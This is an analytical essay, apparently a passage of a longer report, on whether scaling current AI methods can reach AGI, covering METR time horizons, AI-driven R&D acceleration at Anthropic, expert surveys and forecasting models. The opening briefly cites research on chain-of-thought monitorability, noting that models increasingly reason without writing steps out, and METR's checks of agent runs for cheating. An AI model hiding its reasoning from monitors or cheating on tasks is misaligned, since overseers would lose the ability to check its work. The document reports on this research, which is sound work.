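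In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The first reasoning models owed their gains to long written chains of thought, so this finding suggests that pretraining now improves reasoning as well as knowledge. However, the finding is a correlation, and better pretraining usually comes with other changes.

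This evidence makes it hard to argue that further pretraining could no longer improve models in 2024. It isn't enough to calculate what percentage of the 2026 gains came from pretraining, and that percentage may not mean much, because better pretraining also increases what the same amount of RL can achieve.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

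1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the point where it crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is:

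P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. P is one half when t equals h. If k is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A smaller k flattens the curve and puts the 80% point much further below the 50% point.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour.

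METR had to keep adding harder tasks to measure this. In January 2026, it raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In April, Lee warned that the chart might soon be obsolete (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). By May, METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable. The November results depend on a further set of longer tasks.

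A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 27-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points.

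The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate.

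### What a rising trend can show about a ceiling

METR fits an exponential curve rather than an S-shaped one because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. When an S-curve is fitted to early data, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

There might be little warning before growth levels off. On a standard S-curve with a ceiling H, a horizon h grows at (1 − h/H) times its original rate. If the present horizon is 27 hours and the ceiling is 1,000 hours, growth would still be at 97% of its original rate. With a ceiling of only 100 hours, it would be at 73%, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to 4.9. Error bars as wide as those for Opus 4.5 could easily hide that slowdown in the results of a few new models.

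If models have already reached a ceiling, it is easier to tell when they did. Horizons currently grow tenfold a year, so a year without growth would leave the best model at a tenth of the expected level, a gap that measurement error would be unlikely to explain. A single disappointing model, such as Orion, is weaker evidence of a ceiling.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, the same pace METR reported in November. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounted for a sizeable part of spending on compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that RL already accounts for more than half of that spending. The slowdown has not appeared, though the predicted period has another year left.

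### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Over 11 weeks from mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal records of progress in pretraining and RL, compute figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR wrote a report of around 100 pages, but in the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

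The best-documented result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends a good deal on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an earlier estimate of about 1.7, which excluded the newest models.

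Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. He notes that a much larger training run usually brings a one-off jump, and after allowing for the jump at Mythos, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His figure also gives a rough estimate of how much the larger run contributed. If Anthropic's old rate was 1 unit a year, its models gained 1.9 units in the past year, and 0.5 of those, or about a quarter, came from the jump. The 0.5 excludes any steady improvement in pretraining, which is part of the other 1.4.

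METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. That is compatible with Ord's point, since compute can grow steadily while a company uses an unusual amount of it on one model. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR's main reason for its conclusion was redacted, and the scores were just the part left unredacted. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

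METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up has a weaker public basis, because it doesn't come from a measurement. METR's staff judged how much each alternative could explain. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not have sustained it for a year. The timing also fits, because the slope changed at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of its research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

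If the shares simply add up, AI's help accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, or 0.72, and would alone have taken progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Employees with access to the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Part of the gap between these figures is probably exaggeration. The rest may be because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments that need scarce chips. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly calculates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast raise the overall pace of AI progress by only 15% to 20%.

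Other comparisons give mixed support. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, which could mean that the company was catching up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani add METR's warning that the speed-up may apply only to tasks with clear criteria for success.

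METR's search for bottlenecks may be the most useful evidence on whether current methods have a ceiling. METR found none in algorithms, compute or data that seemed likely to stop progress within 12 months, though its view changed several times as new information arrived. Several forecasters have since brought their dates forward. McCandlish's summary is more cautious about ideas, saying that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. One employee said people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If AGI requires a new idea, this kind of help makes ideas easier to test, though most still come from people.

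### Proofs that were not in the training data

Open problems in mathematics are a clean test of the common argument that language models face a ceiling because they can only reproduce or blend what people have already written. A proof of an open problem can't be in the training data. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Anthropic then used Claude to reduce the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

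Earlier in the autumn, AI had helped settle another problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. These systems can therefore produce important results that nobody had written down, so the strong form of the argument is wrong.

A weaker form of the claim still holds. A system might prove a new theorem by connecting known techniques in an extremely long argument, without forming a new concept, and the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe is about concepts. Mathematics also suits RL unusually well because a program can check every attempt. In addition, Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis with a human expert.

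METR found that the improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much, even as the systems began to solve Millennium Prize problems. An index built from such scores can therefore miss real progress, as well as exaggerate progress on ordinary work.

### Success rates on real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the exaggeration is the larger problem. His article *The Real World vs the Graphs* starts from METR's chart, on which the horizon at 80% success reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview. He cites a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of that horizon. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14. By the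 rule of thumb, horizons should double every 3.7 to 4.3 months.

Naam compares these extrapolations with records of what happened when AI company staff gave agents real tasks. OpenAI published such data in September and November, and Google published a similar chart with a Gemini release. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent figure was about 16 minutes, which includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The extrapolated horizon is 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated the length of real tasks agents could complete by a factor of more than 100.

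Such gaps would matter little if real performance were growing as fast as benchmark performance, since even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. He attributes this to how benchmark tasks are chosen. Designers need tasks that a program can mark, so they leave out the unclear goals and unreliable tools that much real work involves, even in computer science.

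Much of the gap in levels can be explained by familiarity with the project. METR times people who have never seen the project, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as two hours in METR's set might therefore count as 12 minutes in OpenAI's records. Adjusting for a full factor of ten would leave a gap of about three or four times.

The growth rate depends heavily on the chosen success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for two groups of tasks in March and October. The last two columns come from applying the logistic curve to those figures, treating the groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

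| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam argues, but it is a rough figure because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

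The difference probably arises partly because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of tasks are impossible because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to correct for this, but the right correction is uncertain. The mix of tasks also changes as models improve. OpenAI warns that this may account for part of the rise in success, but it could also hide progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them.

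OpenAI's researchers act as if the agents are useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computation a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best agents for three months. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

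Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust dates that forecasters read directly off the METR chart, especially for work that needs high reliability. It suggests that models may take much longer to go from usually right to nearly always right than to become usually right. But success rates on long tasks rose a great deal in seven months, so it is not evidence of a ceiling.

### Wider data or better learning

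Dwarkesh argues that models have improved mostly because developers keep adding new kinds of examples and practice tasks, and much less because the models have become better learners. If he is right, current methods will keep working where developers can produce such data and stay weak elsewhere.

The uneven results fit this view. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on a test of machine-learning tasks that models do without external tools, a set-up that recent RL has not focused on. However, there is too little early data on that test to be sure. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running models.

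METR saw a similar contrast when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August.

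Developers also train on the kinds of task that METR measures. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the older task set had only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, mainly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. OpenAI had openly targeted these skills for its Codex models, and any developer can buy more practice tasks from specialist companies. Developers have commercial reasons to do this, so they may not be trying to raise their scores. But a longer horizon still partly measures how well the training data covers those fields.

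*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest from more training compute and more spending on data. That is one person's estimate, and the categories overlap, because reinforcement learning is an algorithm that produces training data. If a developer invents a way to generate a million useful programming problems, one analyst could credit the gain to algorithms and another to data.

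The ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to explain by wider data alone, although familiarity with the genre may have helped. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the matter either, because Dwarkesh's complaint is about how much practice a system needs, and a system can go well beyond its training data after an enormous amount of it.

His claim is probably right about much of the progress in programming, where developers have spent most on new tasks, but the public record doesn't rule out that models are also becoming better learners. A direct test would be to count how many practice tasks successive models need to reach the same skill in a field new to all of them. If that number is falling quickly, the shortage of data for professional work will matter less each year. Outsiders would need evidence like Anthropic's internal figures on data efficiency, which METR saw.

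## What experts say, and how far to trust it

People at the leading laboratories see internal figures of that kind, and many academics have spent decades studying abilities that models still lack, so their opinions may reflect unpublished evidence. Sarma and colleagues call the dispute over scaling arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They divide it into whether progress will continue on its present course and whether that course leads to AGI at all. Readers often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

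### The AAAI survey

The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In its section on AGI, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents came from AAAI's wider community. AAAI also had 24 researchers, chosen by its then president Francesca Rossi, assess the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

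The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, but news reports such as Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* present the 76% as a share of all 475. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% means 76% of about 150 to 260 people.

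That is still a clear majority, since the margin of error for a random sample of 150 would be about seven percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to choose the topic. AAAI gives a similar warning about its results on embodied AI.

Live Science also describes the question as being about scaling up large language models, but the actual wording is "current AI approaches", which includes robot learning, search and everything else researchers use today. "Scaling up" excludes even modest improvements to those approaches, so someone who thinks AGI needs only today's transformers and a working form of continual learning should answer "unlikely", as should someone who thinks the whole approach is wrong. The 76% therefore includes both people who expect what Genewein and colleagues call an evolution and people who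 expect a paradigm shift.

Other parts of the study suggest what respondents and panel members thought was missing. About 62% of those who answered AAAI's question about symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, said these would need to make up at least half of the techniques required for human-level reasoning. Of those who chose embodied AI, 75% agreed that having a body is important for the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's own list of weaknesses includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world.

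The answer about symbolic techniques is hard to check against later results. A neural network helped write the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it wrote in a formal language and a conventional program checked every step. Researchers could disagree about whether that was a success for neural networks or half symbolic.

### A survey from October 2026

In a more recent survey, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers directly about breakthroughs, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the researchers, 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and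 19.4% said they are enough.

These surveys can't show whether doubts about current methods fell from 76% to 52% in about 18 months, because different people answered different questions. A researcher could easily think that scaling alone will fail without thinking that a *fundamental* breakthrough is necessary. The Cybernews sample is also so small that the 52.4% would have a margin of error of about ten points even if it had been random.

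Of the 103 researchers, 23 said AGI already exists, 25 expected it within two years and 20 expected it in three to five. That makes 68 people, and 54 of the 103 said a breakthrough is necessary, so at least 19 must be in both groups. Some answers were inconsistent, since 23 people said AGI exists but only 20 said current methods are enough. Still, a good number of researchers seem to think that AGI needs a breakthrough and to expect that breakthrough within five years.

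### The AI100 report

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an assessment of the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the 12 main conclusions of the November 2026 edition. The first is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and compute, so frontier work is shifting towards reasoning and inference compute.

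The panel reached this view by discussing and reviewing existing evidence together. Stanford HAI, which runs the study, explains that a standing committee commissions each report and a panel of experts answers the same set of questions each time. This year's 12-member panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's answers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel holds this view because good data that developers haven't already used is becoming scarce and the computing power that leading models need is too expensive. The panel expects progress to come now more from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

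These are limits on inputs and cost, so they concern the first of Sarma and colleagues' questions. The panel did not claim in its main conclusions that AGI needs a breakthrough, and longer reasoning is already a current method. The point about data fits the projections for public text. The point about compute is less convincing for the next year or two, because chip supply was still growing about 2.5-fold a year in 2026 and OpenAI's researchers still credited better pretraining for their newest models.

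One panel member, Sara Hooker, who proposed the "hardware lottery", had already argued publicly against relying on scale. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises her case. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats BLOOM, which is 22 times its size. These examples compare newer models with older ones, so they are good evidence that training methods improved, but they leave open whether a large model trained with the newer methods would do better still.

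The 2026 edition of Stanford's other regular report, the AI Index, found that AI is accelerating rather than reaching a plateau, according to Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*. This is compatible with the AI100 panel's view, because the Index mainly measures what models can do and how widely people use them, while the panel was describing the inputs. The panel also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, and warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

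### What the best-known researchers think is missing

Ilya Sutskever has probably changed position the most. His 2012 work on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, helped convince researchers of the power of scale, and he later co-founded OpenAI. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that AI was now back in an "age of wonder and discovery" (Taipei Times, 2024). He later gave different dates in remarks quoted by Transformer, calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and saying that research has now returned "just with big computers". These periods are too loosely defined to show when, or whether, returns to scaling fell.

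Sutskever thinks the missing piece is generalisation, the ability to apply what was learned in one situation to a different one. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh, he compared models to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests, and said that a student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. The analogy fits the uneven results of recent models, which are strongest on the tasks developers have trained them on most.

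Yann LeCun has been more consistent. In February 2025, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He thinks AI needs a world model, and he wants to build one with JEPA, a design that predicts abstract descriptions of a scene instead of its pixels. His broader claim, that such a model would also plan better outside the physical world, remains untested.

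Richard Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a poor starting point for AGI, even though supporters of scaling often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson". The essay argues that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Sutton counts text as human knowledge, and he thinks a model that imitates it never finds out what happens when it acts. He wants agents to learn from the results of their own actions for as long as they run. RL on checkable problems already provides some of this, but the model's parameters stay fixed once it is deployed.

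Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, quotes him as saying that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling. In late 2025 he suggested that AGI might also take one or two more advances comparable to the transformer, though he is unsure how many. Either way, he wants to scale existing methods as far as they will go.

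Sam Altman's change of view is easy to exaggerate. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. About 14 months later he said he would bet that there was another architecture to find, as large an improvement as transformers had been over LSTMs, the networks they largely replaced in language processing. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI, which he has argued for years. But Altman was betting that a better architecture exists, and that could be true even if AGI doesn't require one. He also recommended using AI to look for it.

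Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more confident that spring. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He also had high hopes for a new pretraining run, because better pretraining makes the later stages of training easier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees no fundamental barrier. In a remark quoted in *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, he said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggests AGI by 2026 or 2027. His forecast extrapolates a trend that could level off with little warning, but it doesn't require him to know which abilities AGI needs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in the same post that "it's hard to know what we need", which may be the most defensible position.

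### The companies betting on alternatives

Several of the sceptics have founded companies to look for what they think is missing. LeCun's AMI Labs is betting on world models that predict the results of actions. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from experience, using methods such as continual backpropagation. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is pursuing better generalisation but has disclosed little about how. Transformer finds that most other start-ups hoping to move beyond language models are working on world models or RL, and its headline puts the total bet in the billions. By comparison, Fortune wrote in 2025 that hundreds of billions were going into computing hardware and energy. These sums are a poor guide to each approach's chances of success, because testing a new learning method costs far less than building data centres for a billion users. The largest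 companies are also hedging. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced plans for large generative world models at the start of 2025.

### How much weight these opinions deserve

Experts on both sides have something to gain. Fortune notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending on hardware. In late 2024, when executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all denied that progress was levelling off, a columnist in Taipei Times replied that "they would say that". The executives did have an incentive to deny it, but models released over the next two years largely showed that they were right. Founders of rival companies need investors to believe that scaling won't be enough. Academics have a similar but weaker interest, because few universities can afford to train frontier models and academics can contribute more if new ideas matter more than compute.

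LeCun's 2025 statement is less open to this objection, because he made it while working for a company that was spending heavily on language models. But he could be sincere and still be mistaken, and he had already been wrong about how much physics a model could learn from text.

Experts also tend to think the missing piece lies in their own field. LeCun has pushed for brain-inspired alternatives for decades, and Sutton helped develop a central RL algorithm in the 1980s. They may have chosen these problems because they already thought them important. Either way, their shared view that something is missing is better evidence than any one person's account of what it is. They agree that people learn more from less experience than current AI does, which is well supported, but they haven't shown that AGI needs the same efficiency.

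Experts also mean different things by AGI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that it already exists, but R&D World explains that he meant an agent able to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it, with LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP's definition requires AI to surpass top-10% specialists at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost, and the panel's median forecast is 2050.

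The AAAI survey's main weakness is its age. Since AAAI published it in March 2025, models have become much better at long tasks, one of the weaknesses the panel listed. However, they still rely mostly on stored text to retain what they learn after deployment. Some respondents would probably answer differently now. AAAI could check by asking the same people the same question again, which would show more about how opinion has changed than another survey with new wording.

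## How forecasts change if a breakthrough is needed

Someone who thinks a breakthrough is needed can still expect AGI soon, as many researchers in the Cybernews survey did. To predict a date, a forecaster has to estimate how likely current methods are to be enough, how long the missing idea would take to find, and how long developers would need to put it to use. Few forecasting models include all three estimates. Some convert a missing idea into a need for more computing power, and others leave it out, so forecasters have to adjust the results by hand.

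### A missing idea as extra compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the leading AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra used quantities from biology to guess how much training compute AGI would need, estimated how fast developers' compute was growing, and worked out when they would have enough. One guess was based on the computing power of the human brain. The highest, 10^45 FLOP, was an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP.

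The extreme guess allows for a missing breakthrough. If nobody finds a clever way to build a mind, developers could in principle repeat evolution's search by brute force. In a model of this kind, a missing breakthrough therefore raises the compute requirement and delays AGI, but doesn't rule it out. Cotra also distinguished steady algorithmic progress, which lowers the requirement a little each year, from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible training run feasible.

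Cotra's central estimate was in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that the main error was underestimating steady progress in algorithms. Cotra had assumed, based mostly on one study of image recognition, that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI later put the figure at three. Cotra also underestimated the growth of physical compute, though by less. Together, these errors meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 12 years at the faster rate and about 22 at the slower one. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development and gave a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, it gives 2030.

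Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. None has appeared so far, but he also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then. A forecast that considers only one route to AGI leaves out the chance that another will be faster.

### Multiplying the necessary steps

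Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the opposite approach and listed everything that has to go right. Their target was AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
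| AI learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Robots become cheap and good | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% |
| Depressions do not stop it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. It would rise to 1% if fast learning were certain, and to about 6% if cheap inference were certain as well.

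The usual objection is that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all succeeding, and reaching 50% overall requires an average of about 93% per step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection themselves and say that such an estimate can be wrong if it ignores alternative routes or uses today's odds for a step without accounting for the earlier successes. They think they avoided both errors. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does.

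This supports their estimate for chips well, but their estimate for learning less well. They reason that people take years to learn many skills through trial and feedback, so AI would need a way to learn them faster. But a developer can train a system slowly once and then copy it, which avoids the problem for any skill that many customers need.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start their estimate for cheap inference from the human brain, which they put at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, equivalent to 50,000 to 500,000 H100 GPUs. Current models already do skilled programming on a tiny fraction of that hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for AGI needing far less computation than a brain, and evidence since 2023 makes the lower part of their range more likely.

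### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates AI research as a feedback loop in which research makes algorithms more efficient, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. Its main inputs are the compute available for training and experiments, the number of human researchers, AI's skill at coding, and AI's research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results). The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values to get a range of dates.

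The model has no separate input for a new paradigm. It treats a new architecture as a gain in efficiency, equivalent to many small improvements arriving at once. It also assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. The model therefore can't represent a world in which current methods get stuck and further progress requires a new idea.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use judgement to allow for the possibility that a breakthrough is needed. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly in case data became a bottleneck, and gave a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, thought continual learning and data efficiency were the most plausible limits of current methods. But he wasn't sure AI needed either to greatly speed up AI research, and he expected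 new paradigms to follow soon after that speed-up.

### If compute growth slows first

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that developers have only a few more years of fast scaling left. He calculated that the compute of a leading training system was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. Such a system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and at this pace its successors would cost around $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought companies could not afford the 2030 system unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

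Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips improve for the same money, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. Text would also run short. Many leading models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Nesov cites evidence that such models need several times more text per active parameter. By his estimate, the largest training run of 2028 could need 1,400 trillion tokens, which would mean repeating about 100 trillion tokens 14 times.

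Commenters on the post questioned how long the slowdown would last more than whether it would happen. One expected chip production and design together to keep compute growing about 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Another pointed out that developers take time to make full use of new hardware, so progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. Lower profit margins for chipmakers would also help, but Nesov's side of the discussion estimated the gain at less than three years.

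His case also depended on doubting that RL could create new abilities, and in early 2025 there was little public evidence that it could. That doubt is harder to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. The argument about money holds only if AI fails to earn enough to pay for the next round of spending.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower compute growth would do to time horizons. They assumed that better algorithms come from running experiments, so experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. Once that process settles into a steady rate, their model gives:

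horizon growth = k × (training compute growth + r × experimental compute growth)

Here k measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute, and r measures how much algorithmic progress comes from extra experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the horizon. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as they expected, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

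They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the simple trend. Higher targets are delayed more because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown starts.

These dates already look too late. In METR's latest figures, the longest horizon is up to 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, so at that pace models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks around September 2027, or in mid-2028 at half the pace. A slowdown after 2028 would delay this milestone little, though it could still delay longer tasks and more reliable work.

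The formula also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep speeding up progress without needing more chips. METR concluded that faster growth in compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If that is right, horizon growth isn't strictly proportional to compute growth, and research labour matters more than the formula allows.

### The revisions of November 2026

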